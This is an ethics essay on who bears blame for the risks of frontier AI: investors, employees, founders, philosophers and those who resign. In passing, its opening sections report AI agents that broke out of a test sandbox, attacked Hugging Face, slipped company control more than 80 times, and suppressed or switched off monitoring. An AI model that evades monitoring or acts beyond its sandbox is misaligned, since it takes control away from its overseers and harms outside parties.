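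Other evidence suggests that the general danger was familiar. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company start operating outside its control. OpenAI took part in the study months before the attack, along with Anthropic, Google and Meta. But one of the outside investigators of the attack admits to being surprised by it in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If an expert did not expect this attack, calling it "entirely foreseeable" may partly reflect hindsight.

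Philosophers disagree about how specific foresight has to be. Zimmerman holds that a person must have believed that this kind of event could follow from the act, while others think it is enough to have believed that someone might get hurt. People at OpenAI who knew that their agents could hack and that the sandbox might fail could foresee an attack on an outside company, which is enough under the looser standard. Zimmerman's standard may require them to have foreseen something more like hundreds of agents working together.

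This disagreement matters much less after July, since the attack was a warning to the whole industry. A manager who overlooked a weak sandbox in June may have been negligent, but one who runs the same test in the same sandbox in August is taking a known risk. Later disclosures serve as warnings about other safeguards. Boone reports that, according to the state, OpenAI revealed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Anyone who relies on that kind of monitoring now has reason to check whether it is still running.

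The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If many of those incidents came before July, the attack was far easier to foresee than if most came afterwards. Who knew about them also matters. One engineer might see strange network traffic and another an odd message from an agent, without either knowing enough to be alarmed. A company can then hold all the evidence of a danger that no employee recognises. This is the problem of many hands applied to knowledge, and much of the blame would fall on whoever was supposed to put the reports together and didn't.

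### What outsiders could not verify

People without access to a company's evidence have to trust someone who has it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, which raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR assessed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the "low" rating was probably right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

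The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its conclusions followed from its evidence, but had no independent way to check whether that evidence was accurate or complete. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

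METR has said that for a thorough investigation of an AI incident, investigators should be able to run the models themselves, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

METR had much better access for its next assessment, which concerned AI systems that speed up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other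 developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and without it the public still couldn't check METR's reasoning.

A support employee or an index-fund investor can reasonably rely on METR's conclusion, since they have no means of improving on it. But they can't rely on an old review for long, because a low risk that depends on weak models won't stay low as the models improve. Senior staff have less excuse for relying on METR's conclusion at all, because they can ask for the evidence that METR didn't see. They also have their own company's warnings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be better at acting covertly than the company believes, and may notice more often than it thinks that they are being tested. The executives who approved the report can't later claim that nobody had considered these possibilities.

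## Financial stake: investors, employee shares and profit

Money can affect a person's share of blame by funding a company's work, giving the person influence over the company, or letting them profit from what it does. Funding, influence and profit often occur separately. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a couple who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic still had the use of the money they had invested. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, have influence over the company but should have no financial interest in it.

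### What an investor's money does

A fund that buys new shares gives cash to the company, which can spend it on chips and salaries. Whether another buyer would have supplied the same cash depends on when the fund buys. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 in its November listing, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and that trading opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. Many investors evidently wanted more shares than they got, so if one fund had refused, others would have taken its place at about the same price. In an early funding round, by contrast, a startup with only three interested backers may have to wait if one withdraws, or give up more of the company for the same money.

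A trader who buys existing shares pays the previous owner, and the company gets nothing. The purchase helps the company only by raising its share price slightly, which lets it raise more from later share sales, pay staff with fewer shares and perhaps borrow more cheaply. In *Ethical AI investments?*, a forum discussion, one participant estimated what selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares would do:

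1. The sale lowers the share price by one cent for a month.
2. A $200 fall in the price would add two percentage points to Microsoft's borrowing costs, so one cent adds a ten-thousandth of a point.
3. On debts of $60 billion, that costs Microsoft $60,000 a year, or $5,000 for the month.
4. If a tenth of Microsoft's spending goes on AI, the sale takes about $500 away from AI.

The participant admitted that these inputs were guesses. Microsoft had also been buying back its own shares, so a lower price might have saved it money. A company that raises cash by selling shares, as Anthropic did in November, depends more on its share price. But an effect 20 times larger would be only $10,000, a thirtieth of the value of the shares sold, and other investors would buy if the sale made the shares look cheap.

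Traders matter more as a group than individually. If one trader hadn't bought shares, someone else would have. But together, traders make early investment worthwhile, because venture investors put money into young companies expecting to find buyers for their shares one day.

An index fund usually buys existing shares too. If a saver moves $10,000 out of a Nasdaq-100 fund, the fund sells roughly $75 of Anthropic shares and another investor buys them. The fund's manager usually votes the shares for all its savers, so the manager holds any influence that comes with the shares.

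| Investment | Who gets the cash | Would another buyer step in? | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in an early round | The company | Perhaps not, or only later or at a lower price | Sometimes a board seat or special rights |
| New shares in a popular listing | The company | Almost certainly | A vote |
| Existing shares | The previous owner | Yes, almost at once | A vote |
| An index fund | Usually the previous owner | Yes, almost at once | The fund manager votes |

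These differences don't depend on how rich the investor is. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that up to 20% of the shares in Anthropic's listing were for small investors. Someone who bought $500 of new shares in the listing gave Anthropic $500, while a billionaire who bought shares from another investor the next day gave it nothing.

### An investor who declined

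One person invited to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, which valued the company at about $1 billion, declined because they didn't want to add to the risk of extinction. They didn't want to signal that starting another AI company was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders would be careful enough. They suspected that the company was inviting people known for worrying about AI to gain that kind of endorsement. They recalled that investors would have had no vote, because they would have invested through a separate vehicle whose manager held the voting rights.

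Another forum writer objected that the sum would have been trivial compared with Anthropic's other funding, and that the invitee could have invested and said publicly that this was not an endorsement. A third writer replied that early investors are harder to replace, that support from people worried about safety helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, and that companies tend to leave openly critical investors out of later funding rounds. An investor in a leading AI company also stands to lose money by supporting strict regulation.

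The point about endorsement is the most persuasive of these replies, if the third writer is right about recruitment. The invitee's investment could have reassured a worried researcher that Anthropic was a responsible place to work, whereas the same cash from a bank could not. Refusing probably cost the invitee a lot of money, since the company's value has grown about 1,500-fold, although later share sales would have diluted the stake.

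### Selling or voting

Shareholders who object to what a company does can sell their shares, or keep them and vote. The economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared these choices in *Exit versus Voice* (2022), using a model in which companies harm other people and can pay to stop. In the model, if most investors care even slightly about others, voting leads to the best outcome for society, but selling does so only if everyone cares a lot. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, but neither generally leads to the best outcome.

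An invented example shows why voting can work so well. Suppose a company could prevent $300 million of harm by spending $100 million. A shareholder who owns a ten-thousandth of the company would lose $10,000. If they give other people's losses only 1% of the weight they give their own, they count the harm as $3 million and the other shareholders' costs as about $1 million, so they would vote to spend the money. Selling does less because the shares go to people who care less about the harm. The share price has to fall a little before those people will buy, but the company gains by changing course only if the resulting fall in its total value is larger than the cost of changing.

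This result doesn't help Anthropic's public shareholders much. They can ask difficult questions and raise concerns in the press, but they can't outvote the founders. Keeping shares in order to vote for safety would be easier to justify at a company where investors could win the vote.

### Shareholders and bankers in law

*Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability* (Kutz 2000) places shareholders' liability for a company's wrongs with conspiracy and criminal complicity, because in all three the law makes people answer for what others do. Kutz argues that the law misunderstands how groups relate to their members. On his view, a shareholder would answer for the company's wrongs as a member of a group, regardless of how much difference their own money made.

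His theory fits a venture investor who backs a company's plan better than it fits an index saver, who may not mean to take part in anything. Someone could still defend making savers pay, but they would need a different reason, such as compensating victims.

Shareholders normally risk only the money they put in. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The victims would then bear whatever losses the company and its insurers couldn't pay.

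The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders should cover such losses in proportion to their holdings, without a limit. If Anthropic caused $3 trillion of damage beyond what it could pay, then at its listing value of about $1.5 trillion, the index saver with $75 of shares would owe $150. The seven founders, who hold about 9% of the company, would together owe about $280 billion. This rule would give investors a strong reason to care about disasters that people survive, but not about extinction.

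Courts have treated lenders more leniently. In 1949 an American tribunal at Nuremberg cleared Karl Rasche, a senior executive of Dresdner Bank, of criminal responsibility for helping to lend money to SS businesses that used slave labour. It held that making such a loan was not a crime, even if the lender knew how the borrower would use the money. The tribunal compared a bank to a merchant who sells materials to a builder, and said a bank doesn't become a partner in the borrower's business. It added that such loans might well deserve moral condemnation. The judges convicted Rasche on other charges, including plunder, and sentenced him to seven years in prison.

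The Rasche ruling's comparison of a lender to a merchant is awkward, since the British court in Hamburg had sentenced Tesch to death for selling poison gas to the SS. A defender of the ruling could say that gas is closer to the killing than money is. But if lenders are excused because they are not partners in the business, that reasoning doesn't protect shareholders, including venture investors with board seats, who own part of the business and gain more as it grows.

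### Causing, contributing and being linked

The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, distinguish three ways a business can be involved in harm. The principles have no legal force of their own, but many large investors say they follow them.

- **Causing.** A business causes harm if its own conduct is enough to bring it about. An AI company whose agents break into a hospital's computers during a test would be an example. It should stop, and help to put the damage right.
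- **Contributing.** A business contributes if it helps or encourages someone else to do harm. An investor who uses a board seat to push a company into releasing a model before testers have finished might fall into this category. The investor should stop, use any influence to reduce the remaining harm, and share in putting it right.
- **Being linked.** A business can be linked to harm through a business relationship without having contributed to it. An index fund with a small holding usually belongs here. It should use its influence to prevent the harm, but it doesn't have to pay for the remedy.

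An investor can move between these categories. The UN human rights office advised in 2017 that a bank may come to contribute to a client's harm if it learns of the harm and, over time, takes no reasonable steps in response.

Some fund managers say they can't sell the largest technology companies because they must follow an index. Pachoud and Grova respond in *Index investors can’t shirk responsibility on big tech, AI and human rights* that investors choose the terms on which a fund follows its index, and can change them. On their reading of the Principles, an investor who can't easily sell must use its influence more, and should consider selling as a last resort if that fails. This standard is reasonable for a manager who votes billions of dollars' worth of shares, though demanding for a saver with $75 in a company.

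Some pension savers have a closer link to AI development than index savers do. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* identifies at least 182 pension funds, 79 public and 103 private, that invest in companies developing AI with military uses. The analysis covers 32 such companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It focuses on harm to civilians in war and doesn't discuss extinction.

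Venture and private equity firms choose which private companies to invest in, but pension funds and other large investors supply most of the money. The firms usually put in less than 5% themselves. When a venture firm buys new shares in an AI company, a nurse's retirement savings can help pay for training a model. The nurse does not know this, and often the pension fund does not either. The fund has less excuse, because it could make disclosure a condition of investing.

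### Norway's complicity rules

Norway's sovereign wealth fund has the best-known investment rules based on complicity. The fund is worth about $2.3 trillion (Stenlund, 2026, *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring*). Its rules barred investment in makers of certain products, such as nuclear weapons and tobacco. They also allowed the fund to exclude a company if there was an unacceptable risk that the company was contributing to serious wrongs, such as grave human rights abuses or severe environmental damage. An independent ethics council investigated companies and recommended exclusions, and Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, made the final decision.

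These rules concern risk, so the fund didn't have to wait for a harm or show that selling would prevent one. The rules didn't mention catastrophic risk from AI, although a general category for other serious violations of ethical norms might have covered it.

The system is now on hold. In *Johansen har klare krav til nye regler for oljefondet*, Dingsøyr (2026) reports that the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, suspended the council's work in 2025, after the fund excluded the machinery maker Caterpillar over its role in Israel's warfare. Pachoud and Grova say the minister feared the council would turn to the largest technology companies. He argued that selling shares in those companies would undermine the fund's index-tracking strategy and threaten its returns.

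In October 2026 a government-appointed committee, which can only recommend changes, proposed new rules for Norway's Oil Fund. The rules would let the fund invest in Western companies that make nuclear weapons, according to Wergeland and Lydersen's *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk* (2026). They would also give Norges Bank more responsibility for following up on companies in the portfolio, as NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) explains. Amnesty International's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* calls the plan the fund's worst retreat on human rights safeguards in 20 years.

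Stoltenberg's argument has some force, because another investor would buy whatever the fund sold and Norwegians would bear the cost. But the same is true of selling shares in a small tobacco company. Norway's rules seem to assume that complicity matters even when selling changes nothing. If so, avoiding complicity can cost the fund more when the company is large, but the fund is no less complicit if it keeps the shares.

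### What investors knew in 2026

Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. In it, Nolan reports, the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Anthropic also admits that its models' abilities may grow faster than it can develop safety measures. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, connects this warning to the company's need to have the best models.

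Companies list risks partly to protect themselves against lawsuits from disappointed investors, so 93 pages of risks don't show how large the danger is. But the disclosure makes it hard for a fund that bought shares in the stock market listing to claim it didn't know about them.

OpenAI's prospectus is harder to judge because it isn't public. The company submitted a draft confidentially to regulators in June 2026 and had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Outsiders therefore don't know how the draft describes catastrophic risk.

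Investors seem to have paid little attention to the danger. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, an analyst at the ratings agency S&P answered "No" when asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse. A Bloomberg analyst thought the warnings might even help sales, because companies and governments would have to spend on AI to defend themselves against it. An investment officer was more worried about an ordinary failure like CrowdStrike's faulty software update, which wiped out much of that company's market value.

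A company's share price can fall after a security failure yet be largely unaffected by the chance that the company will end the world. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. If that happens, an investor gets nothing from either $100 of Anthropic shares or $100 of shares in a soap company, so the danger is no reason to prefer the soap company, though it may be a reason to spend the money now. An investor therefore can't defend buying shares in an AI company by pointing out that other investors seemed unworried.

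### Employees' shares

An employee who accepts $200,000 in shares instead of cash leaves the company with $200,000 more to spend, much as if they had bought new shares. The employee differs from an outside investor mainly in also doing the company's work, so their shares can affect how they do it.

Canelakes reports that most holders of Anthropic's shares can't sell most of their holdings during a lockup of up to 180 days. A safety tester with $3 million of shares might find a serious fault in February 2027. If reporting it delays a release and the price falls by 10%, the tester loses $300,000 before being able to sell. The price might not fall, and it rose when Amodei announced his six-week delay, but the tester can't know in advance how it will move. An employee who resigns may also lose shares altogether, as Coxon did.

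A stake can affect even an honest person's judgement. In an experiment that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published in 1995, pairs of participants read the same evidence about a traffic accident and negotiated a settlement in the resulting lawsuit. When they learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned afterwards. Knowing their side seems to have changed how they read the evidence. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company likewise knows, before reading an argument about AI risk, which conclusion would make them richer.

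The experiment involved strangers and small sums, so it doesn't show how far millions of dollars would move someone's estimate of extinction risk. The effect might be smaller for people who know they would die too. A purely financial explanation also fits poorly with the warnings from Hubinger and other insiders, which could have hurt the share price just before the listing.

### Whether profit adds blame

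Suppose two executives approve the same risky release on the same evidence, but one owns $50 million of shares and the other owns none. If the shareholder approved the release to protect the shares, most people would blame that executive more, for risking other people's lives for money. Many American states similarly treat killing for payment as an aggravating factor in a murder case. If the shares only distorted the executive's judgement, the blame would depend on whether the executive tried to guard against this, for example by asking a colleague without shares to decide.

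Suppose two executives make the same decision for the same reasons, and neither is thinking about money. One of them owns shares but has forgotten about them, and gets richer as a result of the decision. It is hard to see why that executive's decision is any worse than the other's. This suggests that profit adds blame when it is someone's motive, or when they carelessly let it affect their judgement, but not simply because they receive it.

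One contributor to *Ethical AI investments?* disagrees. This writer thinks selling shares in AI companies has almost no effect on the companies, but still finds it wrong to choose to profit from actions that might destroy humanity. The choice may be important because someone who picks an investment expecting reckless development to pay off wants the recklessness to succeed, at least commercially. An index saver who gains $20 from the same shares need not want that.

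The philosopher Daniel Butt argued in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) that innocent people who benefit from a wrong can owe something to its victims. In his view, someone who sincerely condemns a wrong shouldn't be content to keep what they gained from it. The index saver could therefore owe $20 without being to blame. This principle applies only if the company has done wrong, which its defenders deny.

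### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At the listing price, the pledged shares are worth $112 billion. Canelakes notes that the prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no fixed timing, amounts or recipients. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a donation programme, and the company matches each share they pledge with one or three of its own, depending on how long they have worked there.

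The founders' pledge mainly affects their profit. It doesn't undo what they have already helped to build, and it need not reduce their power. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that founders who gave away 98% of the shares they held at the listing could still help decide how to cast the controlling vote. The pledge would also leave them with a personal interest in the share price, because the remaining 20% was worth about $28 billion at the listing, or an average of $4 billion each.

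A founder who keeps a promise to give the money away probably wasn't working mainly to get rich. But someone can want money for a cause as badly as for themselves. If a founder believes that each billion dollars will save thousands of lives, a delay that lowers the share price will seem to mean more deaths, and that belief could distort their judgement as much as greed would. The charities may feel a similar pressure. The estimated value of Anthropic's own gifts and its employees' pledges, excluding the founders' pledge, fell from $156 billion to $144 billion within three trading days of the listing. A safety group that expects some of that money has a reason to soften its criticism of the company.

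Amodei presents the pledge as a response to inequality. According to Sataua, Amodei believes that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects, and he fears "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". By that reasoning, the wealthy should pay because they gained so much, even if nobody did anything wrong.

Critics who think the work wrongs everyone it endangers could instead demand payment to the people at risk. Shared equally among eight billion people, the founders' $112 billion would come to $14 each. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, and at that rate $14 would compensate a person for about a one-in-a-million chance of being killed. At a tenth of that value, which might better reflect incomes in poorer countries, it would compensate for a chance of about one in 90,000. Amodei's 25% estimate for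 a very bad outcome is far larger, although it covers the whole industry and isn't only about deaths.

Defenders could reply that the benefits of AI are also compensation, and might be worth far more than $14. But no amount of compensation would address the complaint that the companies never asked for permission.

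## Staying to reduce the danger, speaking out and leaving

A person can be complicit in a wrong and still have made the right choice. Lepora and Goodin treat complicity as a pro tanto wrong, which stronger reasons can outweigh. In 1994, aid agencies in what was then Zaire had to decide whether to stay in refugee camps controlled by people who had led the Rwandan genocide. Food and medicine kept refugees alive but also helped the killers regroup. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières pulled out, while other agencies stayed. On Lepora and Goodin's view, the agencies that stayed could have been right to do so even if helping the killers made them complicit.

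Many people at frontier AI companies defend their jobs by saying they joined to make AI safer. For this defence to work, the job has to do more good than the person's best alternative, which might be safety research at a nonprofit or a government institute. The person should also add no more to the danger than that good requires, so someone who tests models for deception can't use that work to justify helping to speed up training as well.

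The justification for staying can also stop applying. An aid agency that stays in a camp because it is saving thousands of lives needs a new reason once a militia takes most of the food, and it will notice the change only if it tracks where the food goes. Even people with a good justification may owe those they help endanger at least an honest account of what they are doing and why.

### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

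The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave such an account in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He had worked for almost seven years at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, where he studied the risks of advanced AI. He was moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models and the document that sets out how they should behave.

Carlsmith put the probability that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important part in it. He also thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He didn't think the medical and economic benefits currently justified building superintelligence, and he thought the only viable justification was that someone else might build it anyway.

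He nevertheless expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He also argued that the company's overall effect didn't settle whether he should work there. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Employees usually strengthen whatever their employer is doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm.
2. That is only a first approximation, because one person's work can push in a different direction from the company as a whole.
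3. If it pushes hard enough, the person does good on balance even though the company does harm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra employee's general help to a company raises the chance of extinction by 0.0005 percentage points, but their safety work lowers it by 0.002. The employee has lowered the chance by 0.0015 percentage points overall, even though the company might still be raising it by a whole percentage point.

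This shows at most that the job has good results. Carlsmith accepts that working for a harmful organisation may still be impermissible, or that people may have to follow whatever policy they would want everyone in their position to follow. He leaves these questions open in the post and relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies, such as Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, are right to work there. This intuition is the weakest part of his case, because most people judge their friends kindly.

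The benefit of his own job was also uncertain. He acknowledged the argument that most of the danger comes from models that disobey their instructions, which better instructions wouldn't fix. He replied that models might also cause catastrophic harm while following faulty instructions, and that the document could turn out to matter in ways he didn't foresee.

One reader told the writer that his post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that he could have worked towards an international treaty instead. The writer had discussed restraining AI from outside the companies. He replied that a pause mainly gives more time for safety research, which somebody then has to do. But he chose not to explain how he had compared this job with his other options, so readers can't check whether it was better than his best alternative.

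He took some precautions. He agreed with Anthropic that he needed its approval only to write about his work there, and could publish freely on other subjects if he made clear that he spoke for himself. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave and to see his shares lose value. He could have gone further and refused the shares, which would have removed one reason to judge the company too kindly.

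### Whether one employee can influence a company

Holly Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, argues that people who take jobs at AI companies to influence them are fooling themselves. She thinks it made some sense to put safety-minded people into OpenAI in 2016, when it was small. But after ChatGPT showed how valuable the product was, she argues, one worried person joining a thousand others could no longer change the company's direction and was more likely to be changed by it. She sees a greater harm in the fact that people who work at these companies, or hope to, stop warning the public about AI.

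Joe Rogero, who advises engineers never to work at a frontier AI company, argues that influence is hard to get. An employee would have to reach a position of power without adopting the company's outlook, then push against its financial interests and survive the reaction. Rogero also thinks that most safety work at these companies helps them continue, because they use the results in their next product and can point to the work as evidence of care. He is more sympathetic to people who stay to raise the alarm. But junior staff may never see the crucial evidence, a company can move a known whistleblower away from sensitive work, and there may never be a single event that outsiders accept as proof.

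Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Elmore that the claim of inevitable corruption didn't match his impression of people at these companies. He added that insiders can become better informed about AI and get more attention when they discuss its dangers. Hubinger's public estimate of the extinction risk supports him on both points and is hard to reconcile with the idea that a job at an AI company silences everyone.

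OpenAI's history gives some support to Elmore's argument. Several senior members of its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, left in spring 2024. They complained of a lack of support, and the team had reportedly not received the 20% of OpenAI's computing power that the company had publicly promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team, according to 80,000 Hours.

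Another commenter asked Elmore what would happen if safety-minded staff all left and less worried people took their jobs. She answered that almost nothing would change at the companies, but the movement outside them would become clearer and stronger. Her case for quitting therefore depends on what people do afterwards, because a safety researcher who quits quietly gives up whatever influence they had without adding to the public pressure Elmore wants.

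The same commenter suggested ways to guard against being changed: living on much less than the salary, keeping friends outside the company, and announcing in advance what would make one leave. The announcement seems the most useful, because other people can check whether the employee keeps to it. Someone who privately plans to leave "if things get bad enough" can keep changing what counts as bad enough.

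### Advice by role

80,000 Hours' advice depends on the job. It thinks some roles in alignment research, security, governance and the design of safety policies may be among the best ways to reduce the danger, even at a company that increases it overall. For example, it expects protecting a powerful model from theft to be useful no matter how responsible the company is.

It advises people to avoid most other roles unless they trust a company's leaders enough to feel that the company's success would be very good for the world. These roles include sales, marketing, recruitment, fundraising and research that makes models more powerful. Among technical jobs, it describes training larger models as the most likely to speed up dangerous AI, and building applications as less likely to do so.

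Under this advice, wanting to change the company's culture is a bonus and shouldn't be a main reason for joining. Candidates also need to check which job they are being given, since 80,000 Hours has heard of companies steering applicants for safety roles towards other work. The advice fits Lepora and Goodin's approach because it depends on what each job contributes and what good it does. Its weakness is that a job title doesn't reveal either. An alignment method that makes a model easier to sell may add more to the danger than minor capabilities research that the company never uses.

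80,000 Hours also discloses a connection to the industry. Holden Karnofsky, whose writing it recommends, co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, which employed Carlsmith under its earlier name. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The connection bears on how independent the advice is, but it doesn't make the advice wrong, and much of the advice is against working at these companies.

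### Whether philosophers give the companies cover

In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) criticises defenders of longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's very long-term future should be a top moral priority. These people may never work for an AI company. But she argues that longtermism makes building artificial general intelligence (AI with human abilities in most or all domains) look like philanthropy, and so encourages people to overlook the harm AI does now, such as biased algorithms, exploited workers and heavy energy use. She also points out that wealthy technologists have funded institutes whose researchers defend these ideas, which gives them more credibility than they deserve.

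People can contribute to a wrong by making it seem acceptable. Kutz criticised government lawyers for giving legal cover to the abuse of prisoners, and a philosopher whose arguments reassure recruits or regulators could be in a similar position.

The charge fits Carlsmith's presence at Anthropic better than his published argument, in which he denies that AI's benefits justify the current risk and supports a coordinated halt. A company gains credibility when a philosopher known for worrying about extinction goes to work there, and people who hear that he has joined may not read his reservations. Carlsmith recognised this and wrote the post partly to show how far his endorsement went.

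Crary's account also has trouble explaining people who accept longtermist reasoning and conclude that AI research should stop. She calls Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has urged the United States to halt such research, an extreme member of the camp that worries about extinction. If these arguments lead some people to demand a halt, they can't serve only as cover for continuing the research.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

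On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that neither was acting responsibly. According to Nolan, he asked other researchers whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

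The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that the researcher was leaving the industry altogether. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't dismiss it as fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to develop these AI systems.

Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He said he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could profit from a company he had condemned.

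His post had more than 150 million views within days, and two of his former colleagues at Anthropic publicly said they shared his fear. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with getting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate to support one bill. In October Coxon was among the former insiders due to testify at a New York City Council hearing, along with Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

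Coxon had little reason to expect so much attention. Better-known people, including Geoffrey Hinton and the former OpenAI researchers Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had given similar warnings with less effect. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, suggests that people were more willing to listen after the attack on Hugging Face. An engineer thinking of doing the same should expect a much smaller response.

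Forlini complains mainly that Coxon was vague. Coxon named no dangerous project, shared no documents and proposed no law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of spreading fear without proof, and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed no hidden wrongdoing.

Krietzberg's description seems accurate. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so. He was therefore more like a conscientious objector, who refuses to take part in something everyone can see, than a whistleblower, who reveals something hidden. Someone who thinks the race itself is reckless can object to it without leaked evidence. But because his warning lacked detail, regulators could do less with it, and the public couldn't tell from it whether Anthropic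 was behaving worse than it admitted.

Forlini still thinks the resignation had value. By saying so little about his employers, Coxon may have made it easier for others to say they are uneasy without having to prove a case against anyone.

### Saunders's principles

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI after three years on its alignment teams and wrote eight principles for people in the race to build artificial general intelligence. He distrusted judgements about which action would have the best consequences, because people make them while misinformed or influenced by their colleagues. He preferred rules that limit the damage when the person following them is wrong.

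Under two of the rules, people making high-risk decisions should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can and shouldn't impose a serious risk on others without overwhelming evidence of benefit. Saunders suggests that benefits of 1.1 times the costs are too small, but ten times might be enough if the calculation is reliable.

Four more apply to anyone who does something harmful because it would be worse if a rival won:

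- Write down in advance when to stop racing, and have a plan for doing so.
- Keep checking how close the rivals really are.
- Compare the harm of a rival winning with the dangers of the race itself.
- Seriously try the alternatives, including negotiation.

Saunders's last two principles are that people should not give power to anyone who can't be held accountable, and that they should notice when they can no longer keep to their own principles. Signs of this include having information withheld from them and seeing bad decisions go uncorrected. He thinks the safest default at that point is to leave.

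Carlsmith and Saunders agree about much of the danger, but Saunders's rules are harder to reconcile with staying. Carlsmith says that Anthropic lacks an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that he wished he were more confident it would drop out of the race when it should. Under Saunders's rules, both would count as warnings about the employer. Carlsmith could answer that under those rules people should leave when they lose trust in those in charge, and that he trusts Anthropic more than its competitors.

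Saunders's experience also shows what staff can achieve by speaking up. An early draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework didn't say whether the company would release models in its most dangerous category. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release such models unless it could first reduce the risk. The written commitment remained, but many of the people who objected, perhaps all of them, had left by the time he wrote. OpenAI had therefore lost the people most likely to complain if it weakened the commitment.

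### What employees can do together

Employees have much more power as a group. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in autumn 2023, staff threatened to leave, and he was soon reinstated and most of the directors were replaced. This shows that employees who act together can overrule a board, though it isn't an example of caution, because the staff were reversing a decision by the people meant to oversee their chief executive. It also weakens any claim that the staff of a frontier AI company could never have stopped a dangerous project.

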